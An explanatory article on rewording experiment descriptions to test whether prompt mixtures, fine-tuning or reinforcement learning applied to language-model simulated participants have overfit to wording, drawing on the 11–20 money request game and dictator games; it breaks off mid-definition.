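# Rewording experiment descriptions to test what an optimisation has learned

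## What it means to learn from experiments described in words

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can reply to a situation described in ordinary language, so researchers can run economics and psychology experiments on it much as they would on a person. They can also tune it until its replies match the results they want, usually the choices that people made. The rewording test checks what this tuning has achieved. The tester describes the same experiments in new words, without changing the choices, payoffs or information, and measures how closely the replies still match those results.

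Such a check is needed because a model is given an experiment only as text. A human participant sits in a laboratory or at a screen, often with real money at stake, while the model gets an *experiment description*, which sets out the task, the choices and the payoffs. That text mixes details that should affect the model's decision with details that should not.

### How a language model takes part

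In 1986 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 on the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, put the same question to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. They added a line before the question that gave the model a political outlook, from socialist to libertarian, and collected 100 answers for each combination of outlook and price rise. With a left-leaning outlook, the model always rated the rise to $20 unfair or very unfair. Its ratings were more lenient with a conservative or libertarian outlook.

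A model that answers in this way is a *simulated participant*. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a model together with a specification, meaning the role, background and other instructions that turn a general-purpose model into a participant. The software takes the simulated participant through the instructions and trials of a published study, one response at a time, without asking it what the study found. It then runs the study's own statistical tests on the responses.

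Longer experiments are written as transcripts. In an example from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, the transcript begins with instructions that the participant will see possible compound words and must press E if the word exists and R if it does not. Each line then gives a word and the key the participant pressed. This participant accepted "bloodshed" and rejected "bunkpunk", but also rejected "seaplane", which is a real word. A model of people has to allow for such mistakes, so Binz and colleagues score a model by the probability it gave to the key the participant pressed. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower scores are better. A probability of one half scores 0.69, and nine tenths scores 0.11.

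Learning can also be judged without human data. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, study agents that read a description of a household or a small grid world, along with a goal and the possible actions, then choose an action and receive a reward from the environment. An agent succeeds if it reaches the goal, whether or not a person would have reached it the same way.

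Researchers are interested in optimisation because, without tuning, simulated participants match human results unevenly. Across 12 classic studies, ten models and four kinds of specification, Liu and colleagues found limited and inconsistent agreement with the human conclusions, and the choice of specification made a large difference. Binz and colleagues added personal details such as age, nationality and education to the prompt, but their models predicted individuals hardly any better.

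### Three ways to optimise

Optimising here means adjusting a prompt, a weighted mixture of prompts or the model itself until the model's answers to described experiments score well. The adjusted prompt, mixture or model is the *optimised result*. The *baseline* is the same model given the same description without the optimised result.

Selecting or weighting prompts leaves the model alone. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, start from a list of candidate prompts, each a line or two about how the participant thinks, and have the model answer the experiment many times under each. If P is the distribution of human answers and Pᵢ the distribution of the model's answers under prompt i, the method looks for the weights wᵢ that minimise

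d(P, w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ),

where no weight is negative, the weights sum to one, and d is some measure of the distance between distributions. A common choice for d is the KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another and is zero when they are identical. A weight of 0.4 means that 40% of the simulated participants get that prompt. In a variant of the method the researcher writes one prompt with numbers in it, such as the weight a participant puts on their own payoff, and adjusts the numbers.

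Fine-tuning on recorded choices changes the model's parameters. The best-known example is Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, all in transcript form. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same collection. Each model reads the whole transcript, including the instructions, but training corrects only its predictions of what the participant did.

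Reinforcement learning also changes the parameters, but it does so by scoring several attempts by the model and making the better ones more likely. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied it to choices between gambles in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. In one problem, people could take $27 for sure or an option that paid $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%. About 71% took the risky option. The model writes out some reasoning and then predicts that share. Its reward is one minus the gap between the prediction and the true share, so a prediction of 60% would receive 0.89. A small additional reward depends on the format of the answer. The model makes twelve attempts at each problem, and training favours those that score above the average of the twelve.

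Zhu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on 1,462 problems held out of training. The methods predicted about equally well, with mean squared errors between 0.0144 and 0.0155. Because the held-out problems came from the same dataset as the training problems and had the same format, the comparison shows that both methods work on new gambles, but not whether they would work on the same gambles worded differently.

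### Two prompts that fit the same offers

In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. Manning and Horton imagine eight people with $20 each, who offer $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. In their example, an untuned model offers only $3 or $4, so the researcher looks for a better prompt and finds two: "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" and "You are self-interested but fair". They suppose that the second prompt also yields offers from $6 to $9.

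The usual safeguard in machine learning is to split the data at random, choose the prompt on one part and check it on the other. This does not help here, because the held-out offers also lie between 6 and 9, and the random-number prompt predicts them as well as it predicted the rest. A random split detects prompts that fit chance features of a sample. The random-number prompt passes because it captures quite accurately how this game turns out with this sum and these people, but it captures nothing beyond that. Manning and Horton say it has overfit "to the whole data-generating process".

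A $5 game does separate the prompts. Suppose people offer $1 or $2 in this game. The random-number prompt would produce offers larger than the whole sum. A player who gave between 30% and 45% of the $20 would give between $1.50 and $2.25 of the $5, which is close to what people offer in this example. The $1 and $2 offers are invented, and Manning and Horton say only that the fairness prompt would likely carry over. Their actual tests follow the same principle of changing the rules and the numbers, using a game in which players request between 11 and 20 shekels.

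### Overfitting to the experiment and overfitting to its wording

The $5 game is a *structural variant*, an experiment whose rules, payoffs or choices differ from the original's. Structural variants expose overfitting to the experiment, but the $5 game may miss overfitting to the wording of the description. For example, a prompt might read, "When the text mentions a dictator game, give a little over a third." This fits both the $20 and the $5 offers, and it would still fit if the sums changed, as long as the descriptions kept the words "dictator game". The prompt would no longer apply if the $20 decision were described as sharing a bonus with a colleague, with the same choices and payoffs but without the name of the game.

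This is overfitting to the wording. Only a *rewording* isolates it, meaning a new description of the same experiment with the same choices, payoffs and information. The random-number prompt would easily pass such a test, because $6 to $9 is a good forecast for the $20 decision however the experiment is worded. So neither kind of test can replace the other.

Nobody would write the "dictator game" prompt on purpose, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can produce its equivalent, because a phrase that regularly accompanies a certain answer is as useful in training as the payoffs are. A researcher can read a prompt and judge whether it makes sense, but nobody can do that with 70 billion parameters. Aissi and colleagues define the problem formally for agents that train on rewards. Given a set of prompt formulations that all preserve the information the agent needs, an agent trained on one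 of them shows *prompt overfitting* if its expected reward on that formulation is significantly higher than on some other in the set. The definition leaves out the baseline, though. An untuned model might also do worse on the other formulation, in which case part of the gap would not come from training.

Older models of choice cannot overfit to wording because wording is not one of their inputs. A conventional model of the gamble above takes in only the sums and their probabilities. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) point out in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* that in ordinary tests of generalisation, the analyst decides which variables enter the model and can leave the presentation out. But a language model has to be given the problem in words, and the analyst cannot tell in advance whether its answer depends on the problem or on the wording.

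### Underlying strategy and surface description

Dong and colleagues write a decision environment as e = (x, z), where x contains everything that affects the payoffs and z contains everything else about the presentation. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts or refuses it. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In this game, x includes the stake, the possible offers, the roles and the consequences of accepting or refusing, while z includes the proposer's name, such as "Participant 365", "Employee 47" or "Player A".

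The *surface description* of an experiment is the words, names, order and layout used to present it, and corresponds to z. An *underlying strategy* is a decision rule that depends on the choices, payoffs and beliefs in the experiment and not on its wording. A model that followed only such a rule would give the same distribution of answers to any two descriptions of the same experiment.

Different strategies can produce the same behaviour. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, define a strategy as a decision rule that maps the history of an interaction to the next action. If two players cooperate in every round of a repeated game, each may be following a rule to always cooperate or a rule to copy the other's last move. Han and colleagues therefore report only which rule a run of play resembles. The same caution applies to an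 optimised result, because many rules could produce a close match to human choices, and some of those rules depend on how the experiment is worded.

The line between x and z is also not always obvious. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by constants ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard theory this only changes the units, but the models' rates of cooperation shifted substantially. People can also respond to the size of the stakes, so it seems safer to count this kind of change as a structural variant than as a rewording.

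The distinction matters most to someone who wants to predict the results of an experiment that nobody has run, because there are no human data to check the prediction against and the new experiment will differ from the old ones in both wording and rules. A good fit to familiar experiments is weak evidence that a model will predict new ones well. The average scores of Oh and Gobet's eight most comparable models differed by at most 0.028 for new participants in familiar experiments, but by up to 0.244 on eighteen new experiments. All fourteen of their tuned models beat the best untuned model on the familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones. Tuning can still help with new tasks, since Binz and colleagues found that Centaur improved on tasks outside its training set. But new experiments change structure and wording together, so these figures don't show which of the two causes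 a shortfall.

A vaccination trial in Ghana shows that a tuned model can predict outcomes accurately without linking a treatment's effect to the text that describes the treatment. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a pilot sample and had them predict outcomes for the remaining participants. More than 80% of the predicted vaccination rates came within sampling error of the observed ones, but the models did worse on the effects of the trial's cash payments. In the pilot, the smaller payment seemed to raise vaccination by 22.4 percentage points. The models learned a weaker version of this effect but tied it to the names of the pilot villages rather than to the text about the payment. For people in other villages, models tuned on the pilot alone predicted an effect of 1.8 to 6.6 points, against an observed 13.3. The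 pilot's estimates were very noisy, and a village name does identify a real place, but the next trial's text will not contain those names.

A model can learn both a strategy and a wording, and rely on them to different degrees. Oh and Gobet stripped their transcripts step by step until only the participants' past choices remained. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5% of the total loss of predictive information, masking what participants saw and the feedback they got for 75.7%, and removing the leftover template of each trial for 11.7%. Their models evidently rely far more on the content of the experiments than on the format, although a model that needs the content may still need it in familiar phrasing.

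Dong and colleagues tested models that they had not tuned on the games. They wrote 40 versions of each of seven games, all with the same payoffs, and predicted the models' choices from the payoff variables. Adding the version's identity as a predictor increased the explained share of variance by 0.076 on average, or by 0.034 when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Human choices can also reverse between logically equivalent descriptions of one problem, as Han and colleagues note. A simulated participant that never responded to wording would therefore misrepresent people in some experiments, so the concern is a model that responds to wording where people do not.

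## Fitting simulated participants to the 11–20 money request game

The dictator-game offers of $6 to $9 were only an illustration. For a real optimisation, Manning and Horton used results from *The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012), in which students played three versions of one game. They could then fit a mixture of prompts to one version and test it on the other two.

### The game and how people play it

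Two players each request a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20, and each receives the amount requested. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a bonus of 20 shekels. Requesting 20 guarantees the most but can never win the bonus. Requesting 19 gives up one shekel and wins the bonus if the other player requests 20. But a player who expects the other to request 19 does better with 18, one who expects 18 does better with 17, and so on.

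*Level-k reasoning* is a theory of how far people follow such a chain. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent and takes the obvious option, which here is 20. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0 and so requests 19. A level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1 and so requests 18. In general, a level-k player requests 20 − k. The request suggests how many steps a player took, although someone choosing at random could pick the same number.

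Standard game theory instead predicts that both players will randomise, as this game's Nash equilibrium requires. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their behaviour alone. A request for 20 always earns 20 shekels, so every other request the players use must also earn 20 on average. A request for 19 does so if the opponent asks for 20 with a probability of 5%, because 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. By the same calculation, a request for 18 does so if the opponent asks for 19 with a probability of 10%, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

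| Share of requests (%) | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, original game | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| People, original game (108) | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| People, cycle version (72) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| People, costless version (53) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

In the original game, most people requested between 17 and 19. Manning and Horton put the share at 73%, though the figures for the individual requests add up to 74%. The equilibrium share is 45%. Arad and Rubinstein concluded that almost all their subjects used at most three levels of reasoning. Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, also found very limited depth of reasoning, even when people played repeatedly. Choices moved closer to equilibrium under time pressure, however, so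 behaviour in this game can change under the same rules.

### Weighting ten prompts

With no added instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o model played the original game 1,000 times and requested 19 in 87% of the games. The KL divergence from the human choices was 2.7. This measure is the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all requests, where P(x) is the share of people who requested x and Q(x) is the model's share. It rises sharply when a model rarely gives a common human answer. For example, 32% of people requested 17. That request would add about 1.1 to the total if a model made it 1% of the time, but only 0.08 if the model made it 25% of the time.

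Manning and Horton then wrote ten candidate prompts. Most describe a depth of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and explain what a level is. One tells the model to pick randomly among the lower numbers, and another reads "You are Homo Economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. All ten begin by telling the model that it is a human with the usual biases. GPT-4o answered 100 times under each prompt, in two steps. It first reasoned through a few scenarios, then read that reasoning and named an amount.

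The weights come from the general formula for mixing prompts, with one particular distance. Let F(x) be the share of people who requested x or less, and let Fᵢ(x) be the same share for the model under prompt i. The method chooses the weights that minimise

|F(x) − (w₁F₁(x) + … + w₁₀F₁₀(x))|, added up over x = 11, …, 20.

Comparing cumulative shares penalises a near miss less than a distant one. If people answer 17, a model that answers 18 has the wrong cumulative share at one value of x, while a model that answers 12 has the wrong share at five.

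The largest weight, 0.469, went to the prompt for levels 1 to 3, and 0.339 went to a prompt that varies between levels 0 and 5. The random-lower-numbers prompt received 0.114, the level-0 prompt 0.065 and a prompt for levels 0 to 4 the remaining 0.013. The other five prompts received zero weight. Manning and Horton assigned 1,000 simulated participants to prompts in these proportions, and the KL divergence fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

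The baseline had none of the added text, so this fall reflects the explanation of levels and the other instructions as well as the weights. The weights also don't measure how many people reason at each level. Arad and Rubinstein explained their data as a mix of levels 0 to 3 and some random choice, but the prompt that names exactly those four levels received a weight of zero. The weights depend on how GPT-4o responds to each sentence, and several mixtures could produce nearly the same requests.

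### Changing the rules

To see whether the theory mattered, Manning and Horton applied the same procedure to three sets of prompts that have nothing to do with strategic reasoning. In one set, of twenty historical figures, Julius Caesar received 89% of the weight and Confucius the rest. In another, of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, ENFP received all the weight. Neither fitted well, with KL divergences of 2.16 and 2.36, because the model still mostly answered 19 whoever it was told to be.

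The third set consisted of ten prompts of the form "You always pick N", one for each number. It fitted the human data perfectly, with a divergence of zero. The method copied the data by weighting each prompt by the share of people who had picked its number, such as 0.324 for 17 and 0.296 for 18.

Two further versions of the game from Arad and Rubinstein's experiment separated the copy from the level-k mixture. In the cycle version, a player who requests 20 also wins the bonus if the other requests 11. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but people moved towards 19 and 20. In the costless version, a player receives 20 shekels for choosing 20 and 17 for choosing anything else, plus the usual bonus for being exactly one below the other player, so going lower than 19 costs nothing extra.

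Manning and Horton kept the weights from the original game when they tested the mixtures on the costless and cycle versions. The level-k mixture had a divergence of 0.15 in the costless version, against 0.93 for the baseline, and 0.28 in the cycle version, against 0.95. All three atheoretical mixtures did worse than the baseline in both. The always-pick mixture could only repeat what people had done in the original game, so its error measured how much people's choices differed between that game and each new version.

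Like the random-number prompt for the dictator game, the always-pick mixture would have passed a rewording test, and only structural variants exposed it. The costless version, however, changed the wording as well as the rules. Its description has players choose "an integer" and asks which number they would choose, while the original has them request an amount of money. The cycle description stays much closer to the original's wording.

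### New games and new players

Manning and Horton next wrote four new games and recruited new participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Three of the games correspond to the original, cycle and costless versions but use a range of 1 to 10, and the fourth uses a range of 1 to 7. Manning and Horton registered the prompts and weights in advance and collected the model's answers before any person played. Of 1,000 recruits, 955 passed the validation check.

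The 1–10 version of the original game can look like the same game in new words, but it differs in several ways at once:

| | Original game | 1–10 version |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 11 to 20 | 1 to 10 |
| Unit | shekels | points |
| Bonus | 20 | 10 |
| What a player does | requests an amount of money | selects a whole number |
| Worked examples | none | payoffs for selecting 3 and 7 |
| Opponent | another player | another Prolific worker |
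| Participants | college students | Prolific workers |

The smaller bonus alone makes this a structural variant. Undercutting by one still costs one unit, but it can win only 10. The equilibrium probabilities become 10% for choosing 10, 20% for 9, 30% for 8 and 40% for 7. Players in equilibrium would therefore go at most three steps below the top, compared with five in the original game.

A fixed group of level-k reasoners would go the same number of steps down from the top in both games, but the people did not. Their most common choice in the 1–10 game was 8, equivalent to 18 in the original, where the most common request had been 17. In the costless version, the most common choice moved from the equivalent of 9 to 10. Manning and Horton suggest that features of the setting or different beliefs about other players may explain the changes, but the design cannot separate these from the effects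 of the smaller bonus, the new wording or the change of population.

The level-k mixture reduced the KL divergence by 53% to 73% relative to the baseline in the four games. In the 1–10 versions of the original and cycle games, it predicted the new players' choices better than the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's students did. Each of the atheoretical mixtures failed to beat the baseline in at least two of the four games. The always-pick prompts no longer made sense, because they named numbers that the games did not offer. One alternative measure of distance slightly favoured the baseline in the costless game, but the overall result does not depend on the choice of measure.

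This result is some evidence against overfitting to wording. A mixture that worked only with the original sentences would have lost its advantage when those sentences changed, whatever else changed with them. The result cannot show how much of the advantage depended on wording, because the words, payoffs, numbers and people all changed. The reduction in error was 89% in the original game and smaller in all the new ones, but the share of the advantage that remained (the retained gain) would combine the effects of all four changes.

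### A population of 883,320 games

Because the first four games were few and hand-picked, Manning and Horton ran a broader test on a population of games defined by varying six features: the lowest number, the highest number, the size of the bonus, the rule for the guaranteed points, the rule for the bonus and the gap that some bonus rules require. In some games both players win the bonus if their numbers match or add up to an even number, and in others only the player with the higher number can win it. The combinations give 883,320 games. The researchers drew 1,500 at random and, after exclusions, had choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 of them, or about three people per game.

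With so few people per game, there is no human distribution to compare against, so the score is the probability that a model gave to each choice actually made. For a game s with m players who chose y₁, …, yₘ, the score is

Λₛ = (1/m) × the sum over players j of [ln P_mix(yⱼ) − ln P_base(yⱼ)],

where P_mix and P_base are the probabilities from the level-k mixture and the baseline. A choice that a model never made would have a probability of zero and an infinite penalty. To avoid this, Manning and Horton blended each set of simulated answers with 20% random choice. The average of Λₛ across games was 0.43. Since e^0.43 is 1.54, the mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as the baseline did, in the sense of a geometric average.

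Because the games were drawn at random, this likelihood ratio is an estimate for the whole population of games, not only the ones people played. The mixture also outperformed the Nash equilibrium, by a ratio of 1.38, and a cognitive hierarchy model, by a ratio of 1.48. The cognitive hierarchy model is similar to level-k, but each player expects opponents from all the lower levels.

Other figures are less impressive. The ratio against a model that treats every permitted number as equally likely was only 1.22. The mixture's single most likely choice matched what people did 24.3% of the time, better than the baseline's 16.8% but worse than the equilibrium's 30.4% and the cognitive hierarchy model's 28.5%. The mixture's advantage over those theories evidently comes more from spreading its probability sensibly than from picking the most common choice. One of its prompts also fits the original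 game better than many of the new games. The instruction to pick among lower numbers "because you think that's the best way to win" makes little sense when the bonus goes to the higher number.

The 1,500 games differ widely in structure but little in wording. All of them use one template, which opens with an instruction to select a whole number between two limits and fills in the rules from a short list of phrases. The fitted weights had to carry over from the original description to this template, but that was only one change of wording, and the rules and participants changed with it. None of Manning and Horton's four appendices reports a test that changes only a game's wording. Their robustness checks vary the distance measure, the amount of random choice blended in and the type of game.

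### Mixtures for sharing money

The same approach works on games about generosity, where the theory concerns what people value rather than how far ahead they think. Horton and colleagues used six dictator games published by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in 2002. In one, a player chooses between getting 600 while the other person gets 400, and getting 300 while the other person gets 700. Each candidate prompt makes the model choose based only on the total payoff, only on fairness or only on its own payoff. For GPT-4o, the best weights were 0.37 on total payoff, 0.10 on fairness and 0.53 on its own payoff. For the other three models, the best weight on fairness was zero.

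Horton and colleagues tested these mixtures on two-stage games, in which the first player either accepts a fixed division or lets the second player choose between two others. Averaged over four models, the mean squared error fell from 0.182 without the prompts to 0.094 with them.

For the same six dictator games, Manning and Horton fitted ratings in the prompt instead of weights. The ratings, from 1 to 10, describe a participant's concern for efficiency, self-interest and equality, and a search found three sets that together matched people best. The average error fell from 0.42 to 0.20 on the games used for fitting. On eight new three-player games with new participants, it fell only from 0.259 to 0.206. A control prompt used ratings for love of the sitcom *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim, and no combination of these beat the baseline even on the original six games. Manning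 and Horton give no overfitted prompt like "always pick N" here, because it would have to fit all six games at once by accident.

Horton and colleagues reworded one experiment, the question about the price of snow shovels, but they had not tuned the simulated participants on human answers to it. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods, places or events, such as a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday. They also had it write ten versions designed to produce different answers. In all the English versions, participants with right-leaning outlooks still rated price rises as fairer. This pattern held only partly in the translations, where liberals were more lenient than moderates and conservatives hardly differed from moderates, possibly because the political labels mean different things in different languages. Horton and colleagues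 did not run a comparable test on the calibrated mixtures for the dictator games.

### Profiles built from earlier behaviour

Writing good candidate prompts requires a theory of the game. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start instead from records of what earlier participants did. One language model reads a record and scores features of the behaviour from 0 to 10, citing the evidence for each score. A second model then plays the game with some of these scores and their evidence in its prompt. The researchers first select the feature that brings simulated outcomes closest to human ones, then add others only while the match keeps improving.

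They selected features for three families of games and tested them, unchanged, on new participants and new designs within each family. In public-goods games, people decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits the group. In bargaining games, three people trade chips whose values are private. The third family is Manning and Horton's set of money-request games, with 596 designs for selection and 884 for validation. A score of 0 means a match no better than an uninformed reference, such as random requests, and 100 means a match as close as a second human sample would give.

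| Game family | Selected feature | No profile | Selected profile | Best general persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | contributing less after others behave badly | −1.0 | 65.5 | 18.6 |
| Bargaining | proposing trades of many chips | 40.5 | 77.5 | 50.8 |
| Money request | responding to payoffs and incentives | 12.2 | 73.5 | 37.1 |

The general personas are descriptions of people taken from other datasets. The features that worked best during selection also tended to work best in validation, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.89.

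The money-request result is weaker than it looks because Na and colleagues computed it by pooling the requests from all designs that share a bonus rule. A simulation can match the pooled distribution while making high requests in the wrong games. When they scored each simulated request against the human choices for its own design, the model without a profile did better, with an average distance of 0.271 against 0.319. So the gain disappeared for single designs, which are what matter for predicting how people will respond to a particular rule.

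That reversal is not conclusive either, because scoring requests one at a time favours a model whose answers vary little. If people choose 17, 18 and 19 equally often, a model that always answers 18 is off by 0.67 on average, while a model that matches that distribution is off by 0.89. Manning and Horton's likelihood ratio avoids both problems because it compares 100 simulated answers per game with the choices people made in that game.

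Profiles transferred unevenly between game families. Profiles from public-goods games and from bargaining both improved the simulation of money requests, but neither the public-goods profile nor the money-request profile made a clear difference in bargaining. The money-request profile made the simulation of public-goods games much worse, scoring −68.0 compared with −1.0 for no profile. This may be partly because a single request reveals little about a person. The profile also quotes evidence from the earlier game. The model was instructed not to treat past actions as part of the current game, but the researchers could not tell whether a failure came from the feature itself or from how the model used the text.

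Na and colleagues' appendices contain several checks on the prompt, but none that rewords a game while keeping its rules. In one check, they replaced the selected profile with text of exactly the same length describing someone's skills, interests and career goals. This text did worse in all three families, so the extra text alone does not explain the gains. In another, they changed the model that writes the profiles or the model that plays the games, and repeated the selection. On average, the chosen profiles still did better than no profile, but the selected features usually changed. For money requests, three or four features were selected instead of one with both alternative pairs of models, and neither selection included the original feature.

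## The rewording test, step by step

The level-k mixture kept much of its advantage when the rules, numbers, players and wording of the money-request game changed together. A rewording test changes only the wording, so a loss of advantage has to come from the wording or from chance. The test takes the same five steps for a mixture of prompts, a fine-tuned model or a trained agent:

1. Fix the optimised result. The prompts, weights or parameters stay exactly as the optimisation left them. So do the model version, the temperature (the setting for how much answers vary from run to run) and the software that reads the answers.
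2. Write the rewordings. Each has to be a *held-out wording*, meaning one that played no part in the optimisation.
3. Run both the baseline and the optimised result on every wording, including the original, the same number of times.
4. Score all the answers against the same target, which is either the human choices or the reward from the environment.
5. Compare the optimised result's advantage over the baseline on the rewordings with its advantage on the original wording.

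A rewording of the 11–20 game might read: "You and someone else each name a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and you each get the sum you name. Whoever names exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Which sum do you name?" This version drops the words "game", "player" and "request" but keeps the choices and payoffs of Arad and Rubinstein's version.

The third step includes new runs with the original wording, even though the optimisation has already produced scores for it. Those earlier scores make the fit look too good, because the search selected whatever suited the particular answers it used. Manning and Horton avoided this problem by calculating the divergence of 0.3 from new simulated answers, not from those that had set the weights. Both wordings also need the same number of runs, because KL divergence comes out too high when it is calculated from few answers.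 With ten possible requests, a model that matched people perfectly would still show an average divergence of about 0.045 over 100 runs and about 0.0045 over 1,000.

The human choices in the fourth step come from people who read the original wording. Unless someone repeats the experiment on people with the new wording, the test relies on the assumption that they would have answered the reworded version the same way.

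### Freezing the result or refitting it

The five steps describe a *frozen test*, which applies the optimised result, unaltered, to reworded descriptions to check whether it still works when somebody else describes the experiment. In a *refitting test*, the researcher repeats the optimisation on the reworded descriptions to see whether the method arrives at the same result. For the money-request game, the model would answer the reworded game under all ten candidate prompts, and the researcher would calculate new weights and compare them with the originals.

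Refitted weights are easy to misread because very different weights can fit equally well. Suppose half of people request 17 and half request 19, and there are three candidate prompts. The model always answers 17 under prompt A, always answers 19 under prompt B, and gives each answer half the time under prompt C. Equal weights on A and B fit the human data perfectly, but so does putting all the weight on C. Small random differences in the simulated answers can determine which solution the search returns.

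Manning and Horton's prompts overlap in a similar way, since a thinker who varies between levels 1 and 3 makes many of the same requests as one who varies between levels 0 and 3. If a rewording moved the weight of 0.469 from one of these two prompts to the other, the mixture's answers might hardly change. Manning and Horton say that many prompts can generate the same behaviour in a given setting, so they start from a short list based on theory.

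Comparing predictions is therefore better than comparing weights. The researcher can apply the original and refitted weights to the same wording and check whether the two mixtures produce similar answers. Repeating the optimisation on the original wording, with new simulated answers, also shows how far the weights move without any rewording.

Stable weights don't prove much either, since the always-pick prompts would receive the same weights on every rewording.

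### Rewording the experiment, not the prompt

A researcher could instead reword the optimised prompt. For example, "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" might become "Sometimes you think one step ahead, and sometimes two or three". This would test whether the prompt depends on its exact phrasing, which matters to anyone who wants to adapt or translate it. But it leaves the experiment description unchanged, so it can't show whether the optimisation has overfit to that description. A fine-tuned model may also have no optimised prompt to reword.

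The two kinds of text can be hard to separate. Manning and Horton showed the model the game's instructions twice, once before it reasoned and again before it named an amount. A rewording has to replace both copies, or some of the original wording would remain. The instruction to reason "according to your personality" belongs to the method and should stay as it is.

The prompts also share some vocabulary with the game. The level-0 prompt refers to "the option with the most guaranteed money", while a rewording might mention only shekels. A frozen test leaves that mismatch in place, because an optimised prompt that works only when its vocabulary matches the game's has overfit to the wording.

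### Gain and retained gain

The *gain* is the baseline's distance from the human data minus the optimised result's distance:

G = d(P, Q₀) − d(P, Q₁).

Here P is the distribution of human choices, Q₀ is the baseline's distribution and Q₁ is the optimised result's. Manning and Horton use the same quantity and call it a difference-in-distances. A positive gain means the optimisation helps. For agents that earn rewards, where higher is better, the gain is the optimised agent's reward minus the baseline's.

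With KL divergence, the gain also says how much more probability the optimised result gives to what people did. Writing out both divergences gives

G = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q₀(x)) − Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q₁(x)) = Σ P(x) ln(Q₁(x)/Q₀(x)).

The terms that involve only P cancel, leaving the expected log-likelihood ratio per observation, the same quantity that Manning and Horton averaged over their 1,490 games. In the original 11–20 game, the divergences of 2.7 and 0.3 give a gain of 2.4. Since e^2.4 is about 11, the mixture assigned people's choices a geometric average of about 11 times as much probability as the baseline did.

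The gain also depends on how the researcher handles choices that a model never makes. Blending in 20% random choice, as Manning and Horton did for the 1,490 games, would have capped the baseline's divergence in the original game at about 1.7, instead of 2.7. Any blending therefore has to be the same for both models and every wording.

The *retained gain* is the gain after rewording divided by the gain before. In the table below, only the first row contains published figures. The divergences in the other rows are invented.

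| Wording | Baseline | Mixture | Gain | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 | |
| Both get worse (invented) | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Only the mixture gets worse (invented) | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 8% |
| Only the baseline improves (invented) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 38% |

If the figures become 3.3 and 0.9, the baseline and the mixture both fit people worse than before, by the same amount. The new wording is harder for the model with or without the prompts, and the optimisation contributes as much as it did before. A researcher who looked only at the mixture would probably mistake this for overfitting to the original wording. If the figures become 2.7 and 2.5, the baseline is unaffected and nearly all the benefit of the optimisation has gone.

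The last row shows a weakness of the measure. The mixture predicts people exactly as well as before, but the retained gain falls to 38% because the new wording improves the baseline's predictions, leaving less room for improvement. A retained gain should therefore always appear with the four distances used to calculate it.

The percentage reduction in error can fall even when the gain is unchanged. If rewording raised the divergences to 3.3 for the baseline and 0.9 for the mixture, the mixture's reduction would fall to 73%, from 89% on the original wording. The retained gain seems the better measure of what the optimisation adds, since the mixture would still give people's choices 11 times as much probability as the baseline.

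Retained gain is negative if the optimised result does worse than the baseline on the new wording. It is also unreliable when the original gain is small. On Manning and Horton's eight three-player games, the gain was 0.053. If a rewording test started from that gain, a random error of 0.03 in either reworded score would shift the retained gain by 57 percentage points.

### The formal definition of prompt overfitting

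Let J(π, f) be the expected reward of an agent π that reads its goal and observations in formulation f. As Aissi and colleagues define it, an agent trained on formulation fᵢ shows prompt overfitting if a set of information-preserving formulations contains some fⱼ for which

J(π, fᵢ) is significantly higher than J(π, fⱼ).

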